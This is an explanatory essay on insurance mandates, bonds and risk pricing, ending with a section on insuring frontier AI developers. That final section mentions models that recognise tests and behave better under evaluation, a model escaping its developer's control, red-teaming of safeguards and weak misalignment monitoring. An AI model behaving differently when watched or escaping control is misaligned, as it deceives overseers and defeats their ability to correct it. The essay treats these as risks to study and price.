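A surety bond works more like a loan guarantee than like insurance. If the firm doesn't clean up the damage it causes, the issuer pays the state up to the bond's value and then tries to recover the money from the firm. The issuer loses money only if the firm can't repay it.

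Suppose two drillers each have a 10% chance of leaving a $100,000 clean-up. The financially stronger firm has a 5% chance of being insolvent when the bill arrives, and the weaker firm has a 50% chance. The issuer of a $100,000 bond therefore expects to lose $500 on the stronger firm and $5,000 on the weaker one. If each driller halves its chance of a spill, a fee that matches the issuer's expected loss falls by $250 for the stronger firm and $2,500 for the weaker one. The clean-up costs each firm expects to pay itself also fall, by $4,750 for the stronger firm and $2,500 for the weaker one, so the precaution is worth $5,000 to each.

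### Fuel tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana

Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of coverage for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that provided this coverage for about $100 per tank a year, regardless of the tank's condition, and got most of their money from fuel taxes. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax, but Michigan closed its fund, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

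Private premiums depended heavily on a tank's age and construction. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) reports that in 2004 one large insurer charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. At that insurer's rates, a station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 a year in premiums by replacing them. Replacing them a year earlier would cost the owner about $2,700. An owner covered by a state fund would pay the same $2,700 but save nothing on premiums.

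Yin and colleagues compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change:

| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite an estimate, based on that difference, that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years. But Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks.

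Part of the benefit may also have come from Michigan owners acting sooner. Federal standards gave owners of old tanks until the end of 1998 to protect them against corrosion. The number of active facilities in Illinois dropped abruptly in 1999, but most substandard facilities in Michigan had already closed or upgraded by then.

Half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from facilities that operated throughout the period, and the other half came from Michigan's owners closing the leakiest facilities sooner. About the same share of facilities closed in both states, so the improvement didn't come from driving more owners out of business.

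Owners with private insurance had some reason to hide leaks, since a past leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%. But hiding a leak for long would have been hard, because owners must have the site checked when they remove a tank and buyers normally test the soil before a sale. Owners also faced a federal penalty of $11,000 a day for not reporting a suspected leak.

The study by Yin and colleagues can't separate the effect of premiums from the effect of insurers refusing coverage. They collected quotes from three insurers in 1997. The insurers quoted between $825 and $1,350 a year for a new three-tank system. Two of them quoted $3,800 and $5,610 for a typical system from 1975, and the third refused to cover it.

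Other states offer some support. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Boomhower, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) found that leaks fell in seven states after tank owners had to buy private insurance.

### Bonds for Texas oil and gas producers

Few Texas drillers had any bond before 2002, so their experience shows more directly what a mandate adds. An owner is supposed to plug a well with cement when it stops producing, to protect groundwater. If the owner goes bankrupt first, the state has to plug the well. In 2001 and 2002 Texas collected only a third of the fines it imposed on oil and gas companies, mostly because the companies that didn't pay had gone out of business and had no assets.

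Texas introduced bonds in 1991, but a producer with a clean four-year record could instead pay a $100 "Good Guy Fee" each year. Producers chose the fee at 76% of license renewals. A 2001 law abolished this option and required every producer to post a bond at its next annual renewal, starting in March 2002. The bond was $2 per foot of well, or a blanket $25,000 for up to ten wells.

Nearly all the firms that posted bonds bought them from an issuer instead of depositing cash. Most paid 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value each year, but a firm with weak finances or a poor safety record could pay 15% or more and have to provide collateral. For a $25,000 bond, a 2% fee is $500 a year and a 15% fee is $3,750.

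*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) studied what happened next. Each firm's renewal month depended on when it had first registered, so firms couldn't choose when to comply. The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”* reports that about 16% of firms left the industry that year, roughly five percentage points more than expected. The share leaving rose from 17% the year before to 28% among the smallest fifth of firms, but stayed at 7% among the largest fifth. Small firms that stayed cut their output by about 5%.

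The firms that left were, on average, riskier for a bond issuer to cover. In the 2015 version of the study, 22% of them would have had to spend more than twice their annual revenue to plug their wells, compared with 9.5% of the firms that stayed.

Environmental damage fell as well. Departing firms had been abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month, but after the change they abandoned about three a month. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that small drillers accounted for this fall, with no clear change among large ones. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% when compared with Louisiana.

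The evidence on which firms left is stronger than the evidence on damage, which comes mostly from comparing Texas before and after the law. The result for abandoned wells is still convincing, because the state introduced the bond mainly to prevent abandonment, and the number of abandoned wells fell sharply once the requirement applied to every firm. Departing firms transferred most of their leases to other operators, who could have abandoned the wells later, but most of the production went to larger firms with better records.

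The fall in blowouts is harder to attribute to the bond, because blowouts fell when the legislature passed the law in June 2001, nine months before any firm needed a bond under it. Boomhower suggests that firms became more careful early to get lower bond fees. But the issuer of a ten-well blanket bond could lose only $25,000, while a blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars, so the issuer had little reason to charge more for that risk.

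### Compulsory car insurance

By contrast, in the best-known study of compulsory car insurance, *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) found that insurance led to more traffic deaths. They used data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory. States with more insured drivers may differ in many other ways, so they used changes in the law to isolate the effect of insurance.

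In this period, many states also adopted no-fault rules, which limit a driver's liability for injuring others. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that these rules increased traffic deaths by about 6%, although NBER's summary, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, gives about 10%.

The result fits Shavell's warning that compulsory insurance can make people less careful if insurers can't observe care. A driver with $20,000 in savings who causes a $50,000 crash could lose all $20,000 without insurance. With a $50,000 policy, the driver might lose only the $228 a year that a 30% claim surcharge would add to an average premium.

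The method assumes that insurance laws affected deaths only by changing how many drivers had insurance. If states passed these laws alongside other changes to their roads or courts, the estimate could be wrong. *Drivers Licenses for Unauthorized Immigrants and Auto Insurance* (2020) reports a later, less direct test. After 14 states and the District of Columbia let unauthorized immigrants get licenses, insurance coverage rose by 1% and claims increased, but the study found no link with deaths. Those laws also changed who could drive legally, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of insurance alone.

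### Why the results differ

Michigan's tank owners already had insurance at a flat price, so risk-rated premiums gave them more reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance covered drivers who had been uninsured, which gave them less reason to be careful. The Texas drillers also started with no insurance, but a firm with a surety bond still has to pay for any harm it does.

Insurers could also assess much more of the risk at a fuel station. A tank's age and material are easy to check and predict leaks well. The car insurers in Cohen and Dehejia's data, which end in 1998, knew much less about how careful each driver was because monitoring was not yet common.

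Many tank owners and drillers were judgment-proof, meaning they had too little money to pay for the damage they might cause. Cleaning up a bad leak, for example, can cost more than a gas station will ever earn. Liability gave these owners and drillers little incentive to be careful even without insurance, so insurance could not reduce that incentive much. The same should be true of drivers with no savings. If Cohen and Dehejia are right, many of the drivers who bought insurance because of compulsory insurance laws must have had assets they could lose in a lawsuit.

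Tank owners also had to carry far more insurance than drivers do. They needed $1 million of coverage, and a typical small leak cost $60,000 to $100,000 to clean up in the early to mid-1990s. The insurer therefore paid for most of the damage and had good reason to reward prevention. US states typically require only tens of thousands of dollars of car insurance per injured person, so a death may cost the insurer no more than a serious injury.

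Requiring drivers to carry more insurance may not improve safety if premiums don't reflect how carefully they drive. *On the road again* examined US states from 1982 to 2006 and found that increases in the minimum amount of car insurance were associated with more traffic deaths. A higher minimum protects more of a driver's savings, while a premium that doesn't reflect care gives the driver little reason to be careful.

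### Limits that are too low and ways around them

Governments often set the required amount far below the likely cost. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that federal bonds for oil and gas wells averaged $2,122 per well in 2018, slightly less than in 2008. *Managing Environmental Liability* (Ho, Shih and colleagues, 2018) compared bonds with plugging costs reported by 13 state agencies and concluded that state requirements were insufficient. In Texas, bonds from bankrupt companies covered less than 16% of what the state spent on plugging wells in fiscal 2015, according to *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020), a report by the campaign group Environment Texas.

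Blanket bonds are one reason. Under the 2001 Texas rules, a firm with 99 wells could cover them all with a $50,000 bond. Plugging 99 wells of average depth would cost about $650,000 at the state's estimate of $2 per foot. The issuer would lose the $50,000 if the firm abandoned eight wells, so it had no financial reason to care whether the firm plugged the other 91.

The federal government now requires a bond of at least $500,000 to cover all of an operator's wells in one state (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2026). For an operator with 200 wells, that is only $2,500 per well. Utah goes further and asks for larger bonds from companies with more low-producing or at-risk wells (Environmental Defense Fund, *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells*, 2026). This brings the bond closer to the likely cleanup cost, even if the issuer charges every client the same percentage of the bond.

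A rich company can also avoid the cost of plugging a well by selling it to a poor one. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to be sold to lower-revenue firms. After a sale, wells produced about as much as similar wells but were less likely to be plugged. A bond that covered the full cost of plugging would remove most of the advantage of such a sale, because the weaker buyer would have to pay more for the bond.

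Self-insurance causes problems when a firm's finances worsen. Federal rules let large fuel companies insure their own tanks if they pass strict financial tests. A solvent firm then has a strong reason to prevent leaks, because it pays for them all. But a driller could pass a similar test while oil prices are high and be insolvent by the time its wells run dry. In Texas, Darby's *H.B. No. 5123* proposed making the state accept self-insurance or a parent company's bond for some oilfield waste-water facilities. A parent's bond is safer than the driller's own promise only if the parent has money of its own and can't easily escape the obligation.

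### When insurers refuse to take part

A mandate gives insurers the power to close an industry, which governments may be unwilling to allow. When the federal tank rules came in, fuel retailers complained that private cover was so scarce and expensive that many stations would go out of business. Many states responded with flat-fee funds, which kept the stations open but removed the financial incentive to reduce risk. The funds officially required tanks to meet federal standards, but a federal official told Yin and colleagues that states didn't always enforce this, partly because owners and legislators had come to see payment as an entitlement. Private insurers were stricter and often refused to cover substandard tanks years before the law required upgrades.

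Similar arguments continue over higher bonds. In a New Mexico rulemaking, *Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick* (2025) questioned whether the proposed requirements were practical in the surety and insurance markets.

The US government was stricter with oil tankers. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Under the act, a large tanker can't use US ports unless its owner shows that it can pay for a spill up to the ship's liability limit, through insurance, a bond, a guarantee or self-insurance. Most tanker owners had liability insurance from shipowners' mutuals, but the mutuals refused to provide the guarantees because victims could then have sued them directly and they would have lost most of the defenses in their policies. The Coast Guard kept to its deadline of December 1994, and new specialist companies supplied the guarantees.

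The mutuals still insured the spills themselves, so the new companies probably had little reason to inspect ships or reward safer ones. The original liability limit for large tankers was only $1,200 per gross ton. For a ship the size of the Exxon Valdez, that came to about $114 million, while Exxon spent more than $2 billion on the clean-up. A government fund can pay for damage above the limit. Most of its money comes from a tax on each barrel of oil, which is the same whether the oil travels in a safe ship or a dangerous one.

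Tanker spills in US waters fell sharply after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but the act also phased out single-hulled tankers. A double hull can keep the oil in after a minor grounding or collision, so the fall in spills is weak evidence that the act's insurance rules made owners more careful.

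## Regional disaster pools that require governments to plan

Some governments insure one another against disasters through regional pools, because a drought or hurricane can use up much of a small country's budget and foreign aid often takes months to arrive. African Risk Capacity (ARC), which the African Union founded in 2012, began with drought and now also covers cyclones and epidemics. CCRIF, the Caribbean pool, dates from 2007. By late 2025 it had made 81 payouts totaling $462 million, according to The Royal Gazette. The Pacific Catastrophe Risk Insurance Company sells similar cover to Pacific island states.

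A government can limit the harm from a drought by getting food or cash to families before they have to sell their livestock. ARC insures only governments that have a plan for doing this.

### How parametric insurance pays

Parametric insurance pays when a measurement, such as rainfall or wind speed, reaches an agreed level. Nobody has to inspect the damage first, so the money can arrive quickly. Three days after Hurricane Melissa crossed Jamaica in October 2025, CCRIF (2025) announced a record payout of $70.8 million, due within 14 days. Jamaica also had a $150 million catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a severe enough storm strikes. The World Bank (2025) reported that the bond paid in full because Melissa's central pressure and path met the agreed terms.

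Some policies use a modeled loss as the trigger instead of a single measurement. Claims Journal (2025) describes CCRIF calculating a modeled loss for Jamaica's separate rainfall policy. For drought, ARC's software uses satellite rainfall data to estimate lost crops and grazing, then how many people will need help and what that help will cost.

Suppose a government plans to handle the first $30 million of drought costs itself and insures 20% of the costs between $30 million and $80 million. The rains fail, and the model estimates that 600,000 people will need $100 each, or $60 million in all. The policy pays

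$$0.20 \times (\$60\text{ million} - \$30\text{ million}) = \$6\text{ million}$$

If the model estimates only $25 million, the policy pays nothing, however many people are actually hungry.

This kind of policy creates very little moral hazard. Suppose the government had spent $1 million on food stores and an up-to-date register of poor households, which reduced the harm from the drought by $10 million. The payout would still have been $6 million, so the country would have kept the entire benefit. But because preparation doesn't reduce what ARC pays out, even a perfectly accurate premium would include no discount for it.

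Governments may still prepare too little, because hungry families bear most of the harm and foreign donors may pay for much of the relief. Like a firm that expects a rescue, a government that expects this aid has less reason to prepare.

### Planning as a condition of coverage

African Risk Capacity's *Criteria for Granting Certificates of Good Standing* (2016) sets out what a government must do before it can buy insurance and before it can collect a payout. Together with the audit, the process has five main steps:

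1. The government submits an operations plan that describes how it would use a payout, for example to hand out food or cash. ARC's board can approve all of the plan, part of it or none.
2. Local experts adjust the drought model to the country's crops and population, and the government confirms that the model reflects its risk.
3. The board grants a certificate of good standing, without which the government can't buy a policy.
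4. When a payout becomes likely, the government writes a more detailed plan for that particular drought. ARC releases the money only after approving it.
5. After the government has spent the money, auditors check how it did so.

A government must update its operations plan every two years. If it breaks the rules on using a payout, the board can withdraw its certificate, and any payout due under a current policy goes into an escrow account.

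The premium depends on the hazard and on how much cover the government chooses, according to a separate African Risk Capacity summary. In the example above, insuring 40% of the costs instead of 20% would roughly double the premium. A country with frequent droughts would pay more than one where they are rare. The entry criteria offer no discount for an especially good plan, so a government has no financial reason to do more than meet them. Like a cyber insurer that requires multi-factor authentication, ARC only has to decide whether the precaution is good enough.

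### Whether governments followed their plans

The most thorough evidence comes from *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues, 2024). The British government, which provided some of the insurer's capital, commissioned the study. The evaluators reviewed 19 payouts to 11 countries between 2020 and 2023. They also studied five relief efforts in Malawi, Mauritania and Madagascar. The UN's World Food Programme ran two of these efforts using its own ARC insurance policies.

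ARC's requirements did lead governments to plan and to coordinate their ministries better. But all three countries had some disaster planning before they joined, and the World Bank, UN agencies and charities were also helping them. The study had no comparison group of uninsured countries, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to ARC.

After disasters, governments carried out the kinds of relief they had promised, but all five efforts ran late. In Madagascar, a program that should have ended within six months of a cyclone was still going after a year and a half. In Malawi, district councils chose recipients in their own ways, and complaints of favoritism stopped the work in some areas. The payouts were also small. In nine of the 14 plans with enough information to judge, the payout covered 10% or less of the total need.

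Only one of the five efforts, in Mauritania, helped people sooner than the usual aid would have. The World Food Programme handed out cash there in May 2022, a month before its normal program began.

The results looked better against ARC's own target. Oxford Policy Management's *Prospects for sustainable disaster insurance provision in Africa* (2023) explains that the first recipient should get help within 120 days of the payout's arrival. Four of the five efforts met this target. Mauritania's government met it by giving out food in July 2022, the same month it received the money. But the government had learned in November 2021 that the payout was coming, and the target didn't count the eight-month wait, which lasted until the hungry season was well under way.

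ARC aims to pay within 30 days of a trigger. For the 16 drought payouts, the median delay was 116 days from the end of the growing season. One of the two main causes was the detailed plan required in step 4, which was meant to speed up relief but typically took about 60 days to get from draft to approval.

ARC is the only regional pool that ties payouts to plans approved in advance, so CCRIF offers a rough comparison. CCRIF promised Jamaica its hurricane payout within 14 days, while the two cyclone payouts that ARC had completed took 25 and 71 days. Relief can still be slow after a government is paid quickly. Madagascar's government received its money about a month after Cyclone Batsirai in 2022, but apart from one small early distribution, people waited nine months or more for help, largely because the treasury was slow to release the funds. Ward and colleagues recommend doing more of the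 approval before a drought and considering whether to drop the second plan for cyclones.

The audit step was the weakest. For most of the payouts, Ward and colleagues could not find documents on how governments had carried out the relief. ARC has little basis for withdrawing a certificate if violations go unrecorded.

Delays have continued. Gale and Delaney (2026) reported in *ARC to 'draw lessons' after Ghana payout takes seven months* that money from a 2025 drought payout to Ghana took seven months to reach the people affected.

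### Malawi's missing payout

The other main cause of delay was disagreement over whether a payout was due. A parametric trigger may not match the actual loss, a gap that insurers call basis risk. It can also favor the client, when a policy pays without a disaster.

Malawi paid almost $5 million to insure its 2015–16 growing season. The rains were poor, the government declared an emergency in April 2016, and 6.7 million people were short of food, according to ActionAid's *The wrong model for resilience*. But ARC's model estimated that too few people were affected to trigger a payout.

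The rainfall data were accurate, but African Risk Capacity (2016) explained that the model assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, while many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety. That season's pattern of rain was especially bad for the faster-growing maize. After ARC corrected the crop assumption, the model produced a payout of about $8.1 million, or about $1.20 for each person short of food. ARC announced the payout in November, seven months after the emergency began. If farmers had switched varieties to cope with shorter rains, a sensible precaution had nearly cost their government the payout.

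ActionAid, a charity that campaigns against poverty, called the policy an experiment that failed Malawi. ARC said its software was sound and blamed the crop assumption, which Malawi had supplied when it adapted the model. That distinction is of little help to a client, because a parametric policy's payouts depend on the accuracy of its inputs. ARC's confidence also looks misplaced after 2021, when a US rainfall dataset deteriorated and the model failed to detect a severe drought in West Africa. Four insured countries were affected at once, and ARC had to negotiate with its reinsurers before it could pay.

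By amending Malawi's policy after the drought, ARC got some money to people who needed it and kept the government's trust. But Ward and colleagues found that such cases had led some officials to think they could negotiate a payout by appealing for one. A government that believes this has less reason to check the model carefully before it buys.

### Donors who pay the premium

Malawi was reluctant to continue paying premiums after 2016, but it eventually returned. It received $14.2 million for a drought in 2022. It received another $11.2 million in 2024 (AllAfrica, *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group Issue $11.2 Million*, 2024). Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal also left the pool and had rejoined by 2023, according to a ten-year review by African Risk Capacity (ARC, 2024). ARC's premiums grew by 26% in 2025 to $48.6 million, according to Jain's *ARC Ltd.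 posts largest profit since inception in 2025 at $13.5m* (2026).

These figures are weak evidence that governments think the insurance is worth its price, because donors pay most of the premiums. The three countries that Ward and colleagues studied paid only 5% of theirs one year and 10% the next.

Such a large subsidy removes nearly all of the premium's incentive to reduce risk. Suppose a government could cut its full premium from $5 million to $4 million, perhaps by making its farmers less vulnerable to drought and updating the model. If it pays only 5% of the premium, it saves $50,000.

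By contrast, the subsidy strengthens the planning requirement. If the same policy pays out an average of $3 million a year, a government paying the full $5 million premium would save an average of $2 million a year by dropping out, losing only its protection against bad years. A government paying $250,000 would lose an average of $2.75 million a year. It therefore has much more reason to keep its certificate, and ARC could demand better plans and proper audits in return. The missing records suggest that ARC has made little use of this power, and it would lose much of it if donors stopped paying.

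### Flood discounts for US communities

The US National Flood Insurance Program ties both access to coverage and its price to how communities manage their floodplains. Residents can buy policies only if their community takes part in the program and meets its minimum standards, as more than 22,300 communities do. Since 1990, communities that exceed those standards have been able to earn premium discounts for their residents through the Community Rating System.

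The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the program, awards points for 19 activities, including mapping, flood warnings and work to reduce damage. Discounts start at 5% for 500 points and rise by 5 percentage points for every further 500, up to 45% (FEMA, *Community Rating System*). Sacramento County (2025) kept a rating that gives most policyholders in its unincorporated areas a 40% discount.

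Suppose a town's residents would pay $2 million a year for flood insurance without a discount. Raising the town's score from 500 points to 900 would save them nothing, but going from 900 to 1,000 would save them $100,000 a year. The town pays for the work while its residents get the discount, so officials gain only if voters notice the savings.

About 1,700 communities, or roughly 8% of those that accepted the minimum standards, have a discount rating, according to CounterPunch's *Protect the National Flood Insurance Program’s Community Rating System* (2026). Many small towns don't have the staff to apply for one, so the low share doesn't necessarily mean that the other 92% think the discount is too small.

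The discounts look fairly accurate on average. *Federal incentives for community-level climate adaptation* (Gourevitch and Pinter, 2023) used national data from 1998 to 2020 and found that claims fell roughly in proportion to the discounts. It estimated that the system prevented $11.4 billion of damage and gave $12.1 billion in discounts. Work to reduce flood damage had the largest effect, lowering claims by 20% to 30%.

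Other estimates vary widely. In an earlier article, Gourevitch and Pinter (2022) cite one study that found reductions of more than 40%. Another study, of Mississippi and Alabama, found a 6% reduction in communities that earned a 25% discount and none in those that earned 5% to 20%. *Assessing community flood adaptation capacity to reduce flood losses* (Pecharroman, 2023) compared changes over time in communities that joined and matched communities that did not, which better isolates the effect of joining. It found mixed evidence that joining reduced losses.

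A discount's effect is harder to measure when a town takes precautions soon after a flood. Resources for the Future's *After Floods, Communities Invest in Resilience Measures. But Is It Enough?* describes research showing that communities take more precautions after a major flood. Claims would probably fall in the following years anyway, as with the California employers whose premiums rose after an unusually bad year. The flood, rather than the discount, may also have persuaded the town to act.

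A town considering a new drainage system also has to guess how long the discount will last. A federal review council has proposed moving policies to private insurers, which generally ignore the community ratings and price each property with their own models. In 2026, *NFIP Code Blue*, from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, reported that FEMA had canceled the contract for administering the rating system. FEMA said in a press release covered by the Ledger-Transcript, a local newspaper, that it had no plans to end the rating system.

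## Whether insurers could price an AI developer's catastrophic risk

Nuclear insurers can at least inspect reactors that stay much the same from year to year. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, may release several new models in a year. No developer has yet caused a catastrophe. Experts worry mainly that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, shut down critical infrastructure, or escape its developer's control.

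To price an AI developer's catastrophic risk, an insurer has to estimate how often the whole industry will cause a catastrophe, because that sets the general level of premiums. It also has to rank developers by risk, so that riskier ones pay more, and to know how much a safeguard lowers the risk, so that it can offer an accurate discount. An insurer might manage only one of these. For example, it could be sure that one developer is twice as safe as another without knowing whether the safer one should pay $1 million or $100 million.

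### What a clean record can show

If each developer causes catastrophes at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $n$ developer-years (one developer operating for one year) is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out if it would have left less than a 5% chance of a clean record:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad \text{gives} \quad \lambda \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

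If five developers operate for five years without a catastrophe, their combined record of 25 developer-years rules out only catastrophe rates above about 12% a year per developer. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 600 years with five developers. For a policy that pays $10 billion after a catastrophe, an insurer therefore couldn't tell from this record alone whether to expect claims of $1.2 billion a year (at a 12% rate) or $10 million (at 0.1%).

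Even that calculation overstates the relevant data, because it assumes that old models were as dangerous as new ones. If only the past year's models resemble today's, five developers have five years of relevant data between them, and the upper bound rises to 0.6 catastrophes per developer per year.

Claims records also do little to help an insurer rank developers by risk. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 1% chance. The careful developer has a 99% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the careless one has a 90% chance. If an insurer starts out thinking a developer is equally likely to be either, ten years without a catastrophe would raise its estimate that the developer is careful only from 50% to 52%.

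Measuring a safeguard's effect by counting catastrophes is impractical. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a safeguard halves a 1% annual risk, researchers would need data from about 4,700 developer-years with the safeguard and as many without it. About 70 catastrophes would occur over those 9,400 developer-years.

### Evidence that could replace claims

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers test AI systems instead of waiting for claims. This is a good idea for ordinary failures. If a customer service agent wrongly promises a refund in 3 of 1,000 realistic test conversations, and each mistake costs $50, an insurer can expect losses of $150,000 per million conversations.

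Testers can't run repeated trials of a catastrophe, so they measure steps that might lead to one. For example, they check whether a model knows how to make a pathogen, then try to get past the safeguards that should stop it from helping, which is called red teaming. The results are useful to an insurer but only loosely related to the chance of harm. Suppose a safeguard lets through 1% of dangerous requests, and an improvement cuts that to 0.5%. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts now succeeds 39% of the time instead of 63%. With 1,000 attempts, the attacker almost always succeeds either way. The improvement may still be valuable if the developer also bans people who keep trying, but an insurer can't determine that from the test score alone.

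The insurer would also have to guess how many people will try to use the model for an attack and how many of them could carry one out with its help. The value of the discount depends on that guess, as it does with bollards outside an office tower. Halving a 0.1% annual risk on the $10 billion policy reduces the insurer's expected losses by $5 million a year, while halving a 0.001% risk reduces them by $50,000.

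Developers can train a model to do well on a known test, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the catastrophic risks of the company's own models, lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Tests can also become too easy to be informative. A blog post about that assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests for automated research.

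Test results also go out of date. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so it would grow about eightfold during a one-year policy. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, suggests insuring the developer rather than a particular model and reassessing the risk after any big change, such as a new frontier training run. This is workable, but insurers would have to price the risk continually.

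Reports of smaller incidents give insurers more data. Malpractice insurers and American anesthesiologists pooled their claims to find out what was killing patients, and insurers gave discounts of 15% to 25% to doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment presumably helped too, but this is an encouraging precedent for discounts based on shared data. The anesthesiologists, though, had many cases of the harm they wanted to prevent, while an AI developer's insurers would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from smaller incidents.

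Trout and colleagues built rough indexes of AI incidents and usage from public data. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents about doubled each year while usage grew 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The number of incidents still quadrupled, and the worst ones became more serious, from an invented airline refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Insurers can learn little about the chance of a catastrophe from a falling rate of minor errors.

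Developers also have reason not to disclose embarrassing near misses. Schwarcz and Wolff add that sometimes nobody can tell whether AI contributed to an incident. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim's insurer may never find out.

Auditors can answer a narrower but useful question, whether a developer really has the safeguards it describes. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. An insurer that relied on the company's written policy would have given a discount for protection that was partly missing. A good auditor might have found the gap. But an auditor who confirms that a filter works still hasn't measured how much it reduces the chance of an attack.

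As with terrorism, scenario models would have to rely on expert judgment for the frequency of a deliberate attack or of a model escaping control. Modelers can estimate what an outage at a major AI provider would cost if they know which companies depend on it, although Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks this yet. CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* gives insurers a framework for working out how AI could affect their different policies. A single new model can also change the list of plausible scenarios. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, so any estimate of cyberattacks from the month before needed revising.

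That leaves expert forecasts, which insurers can update quickly but can hardly check. If one expert puts the annual risk per developer at 0.1% and another at 1%, 25 developer-years without a catastrophe favor the first forecast by odds of only about 1.25 to 1. Expected claims also depend on how the insurer combines forecasts. If three experts answer 0.1%, 1% and 10%, using the average of 3.7% gives expected claims of $370 million on the $10 billion policy, while using the median of 1% gives $100 million. An expert with a stake in the premium could also bias a forecast, and no one could prove it.

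### What outside reviewers could establish about Anthropic

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, tried something close to an underwriter's job when it reviewed Anthropic's August report on catastrophic risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developer didn't intend. The report concluded that this risk was low as of July 2026. METR's review appeared in October.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would have prevented it. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

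An insurer could use that judgment to price the risk from July's models, but it would have little basis for a discount. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, the low price should last only until Anthropic trains a stronger one. If the methods might have produced the same reassuring result for a more dangerous model, that result shouldn't lower the premium by much.

An insurer also couldn't set a premium from the word "low," which could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. On the $10 billion policy, that is the difference between $100 million and $1 million a year. The review covered only one company, so it didn't rank Anthropic against its competitors.

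Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Even so, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An insurer that relied on published documents would have overrated that monitoring.

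In November, METR reviewed a different risk, that of AI speeding up research too quickly for people to manage safely. It had much better access this time, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. The reviewers again agreed that the risk from July's models was low, but they thought the models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Better access led to a more specific disagreement, which is useful to an underwriter, but METR still gave no annual probability.

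Such work goes out of date quickly. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. That review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic had unveiled the stronger Mythos Preview a month before the review.

### The market in late 2026

Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it, much as property insurers once covered cyberattacks without meaning to. Rosanes writes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that insurers have started to exclude AI risks. Since January 2026, standard wording has let US insurers exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Regulators have approved more than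 80% of the AI exclusions that insurers filed.

A smaller group of insurers sells policies written for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has covered poor model performance since 2018, and start-ups such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, joined the market in 2025. These policies cover losses such as false statements by a chatbot, leaked data and copyright claims, with limits of up to $50 million. A $50 million payout would cover 0.5% of the cost of a $10 billion catastrophe.

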